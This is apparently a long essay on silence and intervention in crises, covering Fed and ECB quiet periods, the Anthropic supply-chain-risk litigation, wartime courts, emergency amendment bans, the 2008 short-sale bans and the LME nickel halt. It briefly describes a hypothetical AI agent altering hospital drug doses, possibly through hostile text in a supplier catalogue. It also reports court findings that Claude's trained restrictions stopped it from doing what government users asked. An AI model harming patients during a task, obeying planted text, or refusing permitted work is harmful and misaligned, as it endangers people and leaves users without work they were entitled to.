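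*The (Not So) Quiet Period*, by Rieder and Gnan, uses confidential data from 2008 to 2021 to show that members of the ECB's Governing Council regularly broke the quiet period before rate decisions, some far more readily than others. Markets reacted to these breaches up to twice as much as to the median speech between meetings. A Banque de France blog post reports a 2025 study by Istrefi, Odendahl and Sestieri, which found that ECB communication between meetings often moves markets at least as much as official policy announcements do. An official who wants to steer expectations can therefore speak the day before the quiet period begins.

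Leaks are a more awkward problem because they leave no public record. In *Stock Returns over the FOMC Cycle* (2019), Cieslak, Morse and Vissing-Jorgensen found that since 1994 US shares had earned their entire excess return over safe assets in the week of an FOMC meeting and the second, fourth and sixth weeks after it. They linked this pattern to the Fed using evidence from interest-rate futures, rate changes between meetings and the timing of internal Board meetings. They argued that investors had learned news about policy through officials' informal contacts with the media and the financial sector.

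Their case for that channel is largely circumstantial. Much of the pattern also falls in weeks when officials may speak publicly, so it suggests a weakness in the Fed's confidentiality rules more than in the blackout. Under those rules, which apply all year, officials should avoid sharing unpublished views on policy with anyone who could profit from them. But if private contacts continue while public speeches stop, the blackout gives well-connected investors an advantage over everyone else.

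### The argument for silence, step by step

Written out in full, the argument needs five claims:

1. Just before a decision, markets react unusually strongly to what officials say.
2. One official's remark is a poor guide to what the whole committee will decide, so much of that reaction is misplaced.
3. A remark can tie colleagues' hands. Once traders expect a cut, a committee that leaves rates alone delivers a shock.
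4. Waiting costs the public little, because the committee will announce and explain its decision within days.
5. Officials will actually keep quiet.

The claim about market sensitivity has the best support, and the record of breaches at the ECB weakens the claim about compliance. It is less clear whether the market reactions are misplaced. A good way to test this would be to check whether market moves after a stray remark predicted the committee's decision or reversed once the decision was announced.

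The worry that market reactions will tie policymakers' hands applies even if traders are right. Gnan and Rieder (2021), in *The (not so) quiet period in the run-up to monetary policy meetings*, list "strategic policy lock-ins" alongside volatility as a reason for silence, though they also call the quiet period a double-edged sword. An official who moves the market gains influence over colleagues before the meeting starts. A speech three weeks earlier could do the same, but colleagues would have time to answer it. In the last few days they might not, which is a decent reason to silence everyone at once.

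The harm from waiting depends on what the central bank says the rest of the time, and the Fed has started to say less. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, shortened the statement that follows each meeting and removed its guidance about the next rate moves. From 2028, only six meetings a year will include a rate vote. William English, a former head of the Fed's monetary affairs division, objected to combining less communication with fewer votes: "The longer the gap, the more communication does matter" (New York Times, quoted in Raw Story, *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets*, 2026).

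Too much silence can also produce the volatility that a blackout is meant to prevent. On 4 February 1994, the Fed issued its first post-meeting statement, announcing its first rate rise in five years. Investors had not expected it, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 2.4% that day, according to Rugaber. A single day's fall is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short blackout works best when officials have explained themselves beforehand.

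### Rumour in a panic

A depositor deciding whether to move her savings will not wait thirteen days for an official to speak, and if the people who know most are silent, she will listen to others. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, said of Warsh's general reticence that markets cannot adjust ahead of time to worries the Fed never voices. Warsh thinks guidance is more effective in financial crises and downturns than in ordinary times. If he is right, a blackout that applies in all conditions will sometimes keep officials from speaking when their guidance would help most. Telegin also asks whether an unconditional quiet period is the best design.

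The emergencies of 2020 and 2023 partly weaken this objection, because both times the Fed acted during the blackout and explained what it had done. But officials need time to agree on a joint statement, and the blackout clause has no exception for an official who wants to correct a false report about the economy in the meantime. In March 2023 a governor could have explained how deposit insurance works, since that isn't monetary policy, but could not have said whether the bank failures would stop the Fed from raising rates, which investors badly wanted to know. An exception allowing the chair to speak for the committee between meetings would cover such cases, and it might only formalize what the Fed would do anyway.

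### Why the doctrine is workable

The doctrine works as well as it does largely because everyone knows the dates. The Federal Reserve's *2025-2027 FOMC Trading and External Communications Blackout Calendar* listed them up to three years ahead. When silence starts on a date set long in advance, traders can infer nothing from it about what officials know. If officials could start it at will, traders would treat the silence as news and probably find it alarming.

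That calendar disappeared from the Fed's website between 1 November 2026, the date of an archived copy that includes it, and 16 November, when Cloud Y found an error page in its place. On 12 November the Federal Reserve (2026) announced a revised schedule for 2027, under which officials will use the October meeting to discuss strategy and will not vote on rates. The blackout policy applies to "each regularly scheduled Committee meeting", so on a literal reading officials must stay silent before that one too, although most of the reasons for silence would not apply because there would be no rate decision to disturb. The ECB's wording would avoid this problem, because its explanation of its quiet period refers to meetings that could lead to a monetary policy decision.

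The silence is also short. In a 2021 survey by Central Banking, a trade publication, half of the 32 central banks that answered had a blackout. Those blackouts averaged ten days and ranged from two to twenty-one. In an emergency, the narrow scope of the silence probably matters more than its length. If the Fed's rule had barred all contact with banks, its staff would have struggled to set up a lending facility over a weekend in March 2023.

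### Speaking about an unconfirmed AI incident

An AI regulator that receives an incident report has no scheduled meeting date from which to count back a quiet period. Take again the hospitals that report, on a Monday, that an AI agent has altered drug doses. Journalists will ask that afternoon whether the product is safe, and nobody will know. A blanket silence would be a mistake, because other hospitals need to be told to check orders by hand. Because the silence would begin with the first report, people would also read something into it.

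The regulator could still borrow the idea of keeping individual officials silent on a narrow subject while the institution makes statements. Its officials would not speculate about the cause, who was at fault or what the regulator might order next. One office would publish what hospitals had reported, which product they were using, what other users should do for now, and when the next statement would come. That promised time would serve the same purpose as the Fed's calendar. If the office has promised a statement at noon on Tuesday, people needn't worry about its silence that morning, but it has to publish at noon even if it has learned nothing.

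The ban should cover reassuring statements as well as alarming ones, because it is awkward to stop a product after vouching for it, as the FAA had for the 737 MAX. Guesses about the cause can also do harm, since an official who blames hostile text in a supplier's catalogue could draw investigators away from a faulty update.

The ban must not cover stop orders. The regulator should be able to order the company to switch off ordering at any hour, publish that order with its reasons, and talk freely to the developer, the hospitals and other agencies throughout. It would also face a problem that central banks mostly do not. If the cause is a security weakness, a full public explanation could help attackers exploit it before the developer can fix it. The regulator may then have to tell users that the weakness exists and how to protect themselves, without describing how it works.

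## Courts and constitutions in wartime

Judges have often waited until a war ended before ruling against the government fighting it. Unlike a central bank's quiet period, which ends on a published date, this wait has no end date known in advance. While the fighting lasts, judges tend to put the question off or accept officials' view of what security requires. Such restraint gives officials more freedom in a crisis, but some constitutions limit that freedom by forbidding amendments during a war or emergency. In April 2026, a US federal appeals court extended judicial restraint to AI when it cited a military conflict as a reason not to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

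### Rulings during and after a war

In October 1864, during the American Civil War, soldiers arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer accused of conspiring against the Union. A military commission sentenced him to hang, although Indiana's ordinary courts were open, and the president later commuted the sentence to life imprisonment. In April 1866, a year after the main Confederate army surrendered, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ex parte Milligan* that he must go free because the military may not try civilians where the civil courts are working. Justice David Davis acknowledged that the timing mattered, writing that during the war "the temper of the times did not allow that calmness in deliberation" which the question required. In 1864, during the war, the Court had declined to review the military conviction of another civilian, the Ohio politician Clement Vallandigham, saying it had no jurisdiction.

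The Supreme Court ruled on the merits during the Second World War in *Korematsu v. United States*. In 1942 the army excluded everyone of Japanese ancestry from much of the West Coast, and the government held about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, in camps. Fred Korematsu stayed in California, and a federal court convicted him for it. On 18 December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three, accepting the army's claim that it could not quickly tell loyal residents from disloyal ones. The government had announced a day earlier that it was ending the mass exclusion, so the army had little remaining need for the ruling.

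Justice Robert Jackson thought judges were unable to evaluate military decisions and should not have interfered with the army's order in Korematsu v. United States, although his dissent is often remembered as a plea for them to stand up to the army. He objected to the Court approving the order. A military order usually lapses with the emergency, he argued, but a court opinion that justifies it leaves behind a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. He would have let the army act and still refused to convict Korematsu. In 1983 a federal judge threw out the conviction after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld evidence contradicting the army's claims. The Supreme Court did not repudiate its decision until 2018.

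Hawaii was under martial law from the attack on Pearl Harbor until October 1944, and military courts there tried civilians for ordinary crimes. One convicted a stockbroker of embezzlement in 1942, and another convicted a shipyard worker, Lloyd Duncan, of assaulting two marine sentries in 1944. In *Duncan v. Kahanamoku*, decided in February 1946, the Supreme Court held that Congress had not authorised these trials. Justice Harold Burton, dissenting, asked whether the Court would or should have freed the two men on the dates of their trials, while the war against Japan was still being fought. He meant this as a warning against hindsight, but it also shows the weakness of late review, because if the answer is no, the men had a right they could not use when they needed it.

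The government won in 1864 and 1944, during wars, and lost in 1866 and 1946, after they had ended. These cases are limited evidence that courts wait for peace before ruling against the government, because lawyers remember them partly for fitting that pattern. The Supreme Court departed from it in June 1952, during the Korean War, when it ordered President Harry Truman to give up the steel mills he had seized less than two months earlier to prevent a strike. A better test would use all the cases, including those lawyers rarely discuss.

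### Six decades of wartime decisions

*The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho, King and Segal, 2005) compares how often people claiming a right won in wartime and in peacetime, using more than three thousand of the Court's civil rights and civil liberties decisions from 1941 to 2001.

A raw comparison of wartime and peacetime cases would mislead, because the justices and the cases before them varied from war to war. Much of the Vietnam War, for instance, coincided with an unusually liberal Court. The researchers therefore matched wartime cases with peacetime cases that were similar in features such as the ideological balance of the justices, the subject of the dispute and which side had won in the lower court. They then compared outcomes within the matched sample, so that war was, as far as possible, the main remaining difference.

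"The Supreme Court During Crisis" (2005) found that war made US Supreme Court justices substantially less likely to rule for the person claiming a right, but only in cases unrelated to the war. It found no evidence of an effect in war-related cases. The paper suggests that in those cases the justices ask whether Congress and the president have both approved the government's action, instead of balancing liberty against security. The rulings on the steel mill seizures (*Youngstown*, 1952) and martial law in Hawaii (*Duncan*, 1946) fit that suggestion, since both depended largely on what Congress had authorised.

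The result for war-related cases is the weaker of the two. There are few such cases, and a challenge to a military trial has hardly any close peacetime counterpart, so we can conclude little from the absence of evidence. The data also cover only cases the Court decided. If the justices put off a dispute until the war is over, it enters the data as a peacetime case or never appears, so the study cannot measure the kind of delay that Davis described.

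The result for ordinary cases is a problem for supporters of deference, whose main argument is that judges know too little about military matters. A judge hearing a wartime appeal about an ordinary police search knows as much as she would in peacetime, so if defendants in such cases lose more often during wars, lack of military expertise cannot be the reason.

### The argument from judicial competence

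In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend judicial deference to the government during emergencies. They accept that officials can make mistakes in an emergency, but argue that judicial review improves government decisions only if judges correct more mistakes than they introduce, which is less likely at such times.

In peacetime, a judge has seen many similar cases, has time to hear both sides, and does little harm by taking a year. A new kind of threat makes the old cases a poor guide. The relevant facts may be secret or change weekly, and delay does more harm. Officials also lack information, but they have intelligence reports and specialist staff, and they can reverse an order the next morning, while a court that wrongly blocks a measure cannot easily correct its mistake as quickly.

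Critics of judicial deference usually argue that frightened officials overreact and calm judges should restrain them. Posner and Vermeule answer that judges live through the same crisis and may be just as frightened, as *Korematsu* suggests. They also reject the claim that each emergency permanently reduces liberty, since governments have often given up wartime powers afterwards. Their argument is serious, and to answer it a critic has to show not only that abuses occurred but that judges at the time could have identified them with the evidence they had.

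The case for judicial deference in wartime depends on what a court has to decide. Whether a bridge is worth defending is a military question, but judges can determine whether an official signed a document required by statute about as well in wartime as at any other time. In March 2026, nearly 150 former judges urged a federal appeals court not to defer to the government simply because it invokes national security (Foretek, 2026, *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*).

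### Anthropic and the Department of War

The case before that appeals court began as a contract dispute. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out its history, most of it undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Department asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

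Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

The Department objected to a private company holding a veto over lawful military operations. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael added that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to it. Even if Anthropic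 was honest, a commander whose plan depends on a tool needs to know that it will not refuse a lawful task halfway through.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing up to six months for a phase-out at agencies such as the Department. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on civilian work. He signed a formal determination on 3 March. (The export-control directive that suspended two Anthropic models in June was a separate action.)

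The Department relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it | A federal trial court in San Francisco | A federal appeals court in Washington |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Interim ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Stay refused, 8 April |
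| Ruling on the merits | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Department, 25 September |

Both statutes require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Under section 4713, the Department must normally give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. The secretary may act first if he finds that an urgent national security interest requires it, but he must then give the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable. Hegseth used this emergency procedure.

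### An injunction in March and a refusal in April

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled first. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* barred the agencies from enforcing the challenged measures while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasted her 43-page criticism of the Pentagon with the four-page ruling that judges in Washington issued thirteen days later.

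In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), D.C. Circuit judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused a stay. They skipped the usual first question, whether the challenger is likely to win, calling the issues "novel and difficult". They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against a court managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, and concluded that the balance favored the government. They also cited *Trump v. Hawaii*, the 2018 decision in which the Supreme Court repudiated *Korematsu*, for the general rule that courts do not lightly override national security judgments.

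The refusal was a fairly pure example of a timing doctrine. The judges cited the conflict as a reason not to act yet and left open whether the exclusion was lawful. They also ordered a fast schedule, with argument on 19 May, because Anthropic had raised substantial challenges. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, but the judges had not ruled on the merits.

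Two of the order's premises are open to question. The judges said a stay would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier, but the Department could still have ended its own contracts in the ordinary way. As Lin later noted, nobody disputed its freedom to choose suppliers. A stay would mainly have limited its power to exclude Anthropic from other companies' military work. The judges also treated Claude's updates and built-in safeguards as a reason for concern, yet in the same order they asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect the models before or after delivery. They were weighing a risk before they knew how it worked. That is hard to avoid in an emergency motion, but it is a reason to revisit the balance once the parties have answered.

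The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* noted on the day of the order that it was unclear how it fit with Lin's injunction. One court had stopped the government during the conflict and the other had declined to, so contractors needed legal advice to work out which ban still applied.

The Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* reported that, at the May argument, Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", while Rao seemed sympathetic to the view that judges should not second-guess such risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas's worry that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao's description of it as "a fundamental black box".

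### Opposite rulings on the merits

On 27 August Lin decided most of the California case for Anthropic without a trial. She found that the government had retaliated against the company's speech in violation of the First Amendment, failed to give it a required hearing before acting, and exceeded section 3252. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a backdoor. Unrebutted evidence showed that a delivered model is static and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it had lost trust in Anthropic, which the record linked largely to the company's public criticism.

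The government's own conduct counted heavily against it. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he declared it a threat. On 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about contract language: "I think we are very close here." In April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on serious security questions, but found no articulable basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its product.

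Joel Thayer, a lawyer who had filed a brief supporting the Department, agreed that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review. But he objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the judgment gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit largely took Thayer's side in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Department had ample support for finding a risk under section 4713. The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin described one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. The majority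 also held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards satisfied due process.

The majority rejected the retaliation claim because of the order of events (quoted in Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The Department had awarded Anthropic a contract and sought to expand the relationship even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Department acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. Henderson dissented on the statute. In her reading, a company that is "honest and upfront" about limiting how customers use its product does not pose the kind of risk Congress had in mind (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

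The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. An American supplier that is open about its restrictions fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". A model that cannot be altered after delivery can also still carry restrictions from its training. The courts do disagree about retaliation, though they reviewed different measures. The majority's chronology is good evidence that the refusal prompted the Department to drop Anthropic from its own supply chain. It explains much less well why Hegseth also told military contractors to stop all civilian business with the company, which was one of the measures before Lin.

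Lin's judgment was still in effect when the appeals court ruled in September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the litigation was continuing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

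### What deference bought and what it cost

The Anthropic litigation partly supports the claim that courts lack information. Judges are poorly placed to say how much risk of refusal a commander should tolerate from a tool, and a wrong answer could get people killed. But technical evidence settled whether Anthropic could disable a model after delivery, and the government changed its theory under questioning. A court that deferred fully in March would have accepted a fear of backdoors that the government's own lawyers later played down. A court also needed no military training to see that the record did not show what less intrusive measures officials had considered.

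The "black box" argument shows how deference can expand when the subject is AI. If opacity and unpredictability are enough to establish a risk, every large AI model qualifies, including those of Anthropic's competitors. A court that defers on this ground lets the Department choose which suppliers to exclude without showing that they are more dangerous than the rest.

The harm a mistaken court order could do also depends on what it requires. Forcing the military to keep using Claude would have been a drastic step. Requiring the Department to hear Anthropic before excluding it would have risked much less harm, particularly as the Department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The gradual withdrawal can fairly be defended as prudent, since abruptly removing software from military systems during a conflict is also dangerous. But that does not explain why the company could not have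 had a week or two to respond during the phase-out.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. That loss would be far less serious than years in a camp, and the judges in April were right to treat it differently from a loss of liberty. But they had also found that Anthropic would not be able to recover the money.

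Events gave the least support to the claim that judicial review can wait. On 5 March the Department told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that would have ended on 1 September. Even on an expedited schedule, the appeals court did not rule until 25 September, 206 days after the determination. Had Anthropic won, much of the exclusion it was challenging would already have happened. The Supreme Court decided the steel seizure case, also during a war, in about a quarter of that time.

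Jackson's worry about precedent applies more to the September appeals ruling than to the April one. The April order left the exclusion in place without declaring it lawful, which is close to what he recommended, and it set little precedent. The September opinion interpreted the statute, and that interpretation will outlast both the conflict and this contract. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic told the full court that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Whether or not that is fair to the majority, a later secretary could cite the opinion in peacetime against a supplier that had no part in this dispute.

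A court that defers during a conflict can reduce this danger by saying that its ruling depends on the conflict and setting a date to review it. It can also decide procedural questions quickly without ruling on the choice of supplier. Neither step requires a judge to evaluate a military operation.

### Constitutions that forbid amendment in an emergency

Jackson feared that a wartime exception would become permanent. Some constitutions guard against one version of this by barring amendments during an emergency, so a government can use its existing powers but cannot change the constitutional limits on them.

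Article 89 of the French constitution forbids starting or continuing an amendment "where the integrity of national territory is placed in jeopardy". The rule reflects a vote in July 1940, when parliament, meeting at Vichy after the German invasion, decided by 569 to 80 to let Marshal Philippe Pétain draw up a new constitution. The vote followed a legal procedure, but much of the country was under occupation. The article does not say who decides that the territory is in jeopardy. In 2003 the Constitutional Council held that it had no power to review constitutional amendments, so enforcement depends largely on the politicians the article is meant to restrain.

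Spain's trigger is clearer. Article 169 forbids initiating an amendment "in time of war" or during any of three formal states of emergency (alarm, exception and siege), and anyone can look up whether the government has declared one. But the mildest, the state of alarm, covers events that hardly threaten the constitution. Spain declared one in December 2010 over a walkout by air traffic controllers, so nobody could begin to amend the constitution until it ended in January. Unlike the French text, the Spanish one does not stop an amendment already under way.

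Article 157 of Ukraine's constitution prohibits any amendment "in conditions of martial law or a state of emergency". Ukraine declared martial law on 24 February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion, and parliament repeatedly renewed it. The ban protects Ukrainians from constitutional changes made under bombardment or extracted by an invader. It could also obstruct a peace settlement. Since 2019 the constitution has included the aim of joining NATO. A government that agreed to drop that aim could not amend the text until martial law ended, and by then it might have lost its leverage or its majority.

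Belgium, Portugal, Romania, Estonia, Lithuania and Brazil have similar bars on amending the constitution during an emergency. Hungary does not. In December 2020, during a pandemic state of emergency, its parliament amended the constitution to define a mother as a woman and a father as a man, a change unrelated to the pandemic. A bar would at least have delayed the amendment until the emergency ended.

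These clauses avoid the one-sidedness of the Purcell principle, because they bar everyone from amending the constitution. They also leave officials free to detain a suspect, close a port or requisition a factory under existing law, so the country can still defend itself. That works only if existing law contains usable emergency powers. If it does not, no one can add them to the constitution while the bar applies, and officials may stretch other powers to fill the gap.

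A government can also trigger some of these bars itself. Brazil's constitution forbids amendments during a "federal intervention", which President Michel Temer used in February 2018 to put the army in charge of public security in Rio de Janeiro. His own pension reform needed an amendment, and the reform stalled. Temer was already short of votes for it, so the intervention gave him a respectable reason to stop trying. A president could also use and keep renewing an intervention to block someone else's amendment.

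The United States Constitution, unlike Spain's, does not bar Congress from starting an amendment during a war. Congress approved the Thirteenth Amendment, abolishing slavery, in January 1865, during the Civil War, when the seceded states had almost no members in Congress. Under a rule like Spain's, Congress could not have started the amendment process until the war was over.

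## Improvised and preset intervention in markets, aviation and drilling

In a crisis, regulators of markets, aircraft and oil wells also depend on the powers they already have. They have sometimes had to invent a measure within days and sometimes applied one they had written years earlier.

Even the improvised measures usually had some legal basis. Officials had a general power to intervene, and they decided on the spot whom to cover, how long to act and what would end the intervention.

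### The 2008 bans on short selling

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. In September 2008, as the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and other bank shares plunged, regulators blamed short sellers for the falls. After the market closed on Thursday 18 September, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned most short sales in 797 financial stocks, effective immediately. The SEC used a standing emergency power that limited the ban to thirty calendar days.

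The SEC had to start fixing the ban within three days. On Sunday it let the exchanges choose which stocks to cover. The New York Stock Exchange added 76 on Monday and Tuesday, including financial firms that the SEC had overlooked. The exchanges also added industrial companies with large lending arms, such as General Motors. Eight firms asked to come off the list. The SEC extended the ban on 2 October and let it lapse on 8 October, three business days after the president signed the bank rescue into law.

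The SEC did draw on experience for one feature of its 2008 short-sale ban, which exempted market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell. When the New York exchange banned all short sales in 1931, even by market makers, buyers realised that hardly anyone could sell against them and drove prices up.

To measure what the ban did, Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013), in *Shackling Short Sellers*, paired 727 banned stocks with 727 that the SEC never banned. Each pair shared an exchange, either both had traded options or neither did, and the two were close in market value and trading volume. For pair *i* on day *t* they estimated

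Y*ᵢₜ* = α*ᵢ* + βD*ᵢₜ* + θX*ᵢₜ* + ε*ᵢₜ*

Y is the difference between the two stocks in a measure such as trading cost. D equals 1 while the ban applies and 0 otherwise. α captures any lasting difference between the two stocks, X controls for changes in size, volume, volatility and share price, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β is then the effect of the ban, provided nothing else affected only the banned stocks at the same time.

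Among the largest quarter of companies covered by the ban, short sales fell from 28.2% of trading to 6.6%. Trading costs rose, as measured by the effective spread, which is twice the gap between the price a trader gets and the midpoint of the best quotes. Across all the pairs, the ban widened the spread by 0.35 percentage points, adding about $35 to the cost of buying and then selling $10,000 of shares. The ban had no reliable effect on the smallest companies, where short selling hardly changed.

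The assumption that nothing else affected the banned stocks is hard to accept for September 2008, when banks had troubles that most of their matches did not. Boehmer and colleagues checked the estimate in two ways. Among 62 pairs from the same industries, the increase shrank to 0.10 points and was only marginally significant. Among companies added to the list later, it was 0.33 points. The ban very probably made trading more expensive, but the 0.35-point estimate may be too high. There is also little evidence that it propped up prices. Shares in the later additions did not jump when the ban was extended to them, and they lagged behind their matches while it lasted.

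Other countries provide a partial check, because they imposed and lifted their bans on different dates. Beber and Pagano (2011), in *Short-Selling Bans around the World*, followed 16,491 stocks in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. In the twelve countries that banned short sales only in financial stocks, spreads were 2.75 percentage points wider under full bans. Adjusting for each day's market-wide conditions reduced the difference to 0.46 points, fairly close to the American estimate, so most of the raw difference reflected the crisis. Bans also made prices slower to reflect bad news. They did not support prices, except possibly in the United States, where news of the bank rescue arrived at the same time. Spreads were narrower under rules that only required short sellers to disclose their positions, so a milder measure may have worked better.

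The studies disagree about small companies. In Beber and Pagano's sample, small companies suffered more than large ones. Boehmer and colleagues point out that Japan and South Korea, which had long bans on every stock, account for 62% of the ban days in Beber and Pagano's sample, while the United States accounts for only 1%.

Supporters of the ban could fairly argue that it helped the market as a whole, which neither design can rule out. If the ban calmed everyone, the unbanned stocks would have gained too, and comparing the two groups would miss the benefit. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said on 19 September that the order would "restore equilibrium to markets", but on 31 December he told Reuters that the commission would not do it again because the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits.

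### Nickel, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) sets prices that metal users around the world rely on. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the price of nickel for delivery in three months more than trebled in three trading days. Traders who had bet on a fall had to buy nickel to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. As it rose, the exchange's clearing house, which guarantees every trade, demanded more cash from members as security.

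The exchange already had a preset control. Since 2018 it had used price bands, which automatically reject orders too far from the current price. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later reconstructed what became of them in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025):

| London time | Price per tonne | What happened at the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March, early hours | Up from just under $30,000 | Staff in Hong Kong widened the nickel band from $2,350 to $6,000 |
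| 7 March, 6.59pm | $50,300 | London staff had suspended and reapplied the bands several times that day |
| 8 March, 4.49am | $60,000 | Hong Kong staff suspended the bands altogether |
| 8 March, 6.08am | $101,365 | Senior managers had just begun to discuss the price |
| 8 March, 8.15am | Above $80,000 | The exchange suspended nickel trading |

The overnight staff thought the bands were meant to catch typing errors and faulty algorithms. Traders were telling them the orders were genuine, so the staff let the orders through. The staff's routine emails about the price went to mailboxes that nobody read at night. The managers who could halt the market were off duty in London and did not learn until about 9 March that the bands had been off.

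*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the red button beside an escalator to show how a stop can fail. People may press it without cause, or they may not press it when someone needs help. At a station in Massachusetts in February 2026, people passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. The nickel bands failed differently, because the staff on duty switched off the automatic control and the people with authority to replace it did not know they had done so.

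After suspending trading, the exchange had to decide what to do with the trades already made that morning. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) sets out the options that its executives discussed in a 52-minute meeting:

- They could let the trades stand and demand security at the new prices. Members would have owed $19.75 billion at short notice, and the exchange expected at least five to default.
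- They could let the trades stand but calculate security from the previous day's price, which the clearing house thought would leave it short of cover.
- They could reprice the trades, which would impose bargains that nobody had agreed to.
- They could cancel them.

The chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight because nobody could identify the minute when the market had become disorderly. This was much harsher than a halt, because it undid completed trades instead of only preventing new ones. The hedge fund Elliott put its lost profit at about $456 million.

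Elliott sued and lost. A standing rule let the exchange cancel trades where it considered this appropriate, and the law behind the rule limited that to exceptional cases. Elliott argued that the exchange needed a published policy on when it would do so. The Court of Appeal disagreed, adding that defining exceptional circumstances in advance might be undesirable. It corrected the lower court on one point, holding that judges must decide for themselves whether a procedure was fair rather than defer to the exchange. But it upheld the cancellation, calling the price movement "a once in a generation event", as Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* reported. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025, and three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases, according to the LME's *Judicial review*.

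The courts ruled that the exchange could lawfully cancel the trades, but in March 2025 the FCA fined it £9,245,900 for inadequate controls. The court had described the bands as a check that let any genuine trade through. In the FCA's view, the exchange was also supposed to use them against genuine trades that threatened an orderly market, and it had never told its staff this.

It is unclear whether working bands would have prevented the crisis. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) quotes the exchange's reply that the FCA did not find that they would have. The FCA thought the biggest cause was large private positions outside the exchange, which the exchange could not see. The FCA found only that the exchange's failures let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have.

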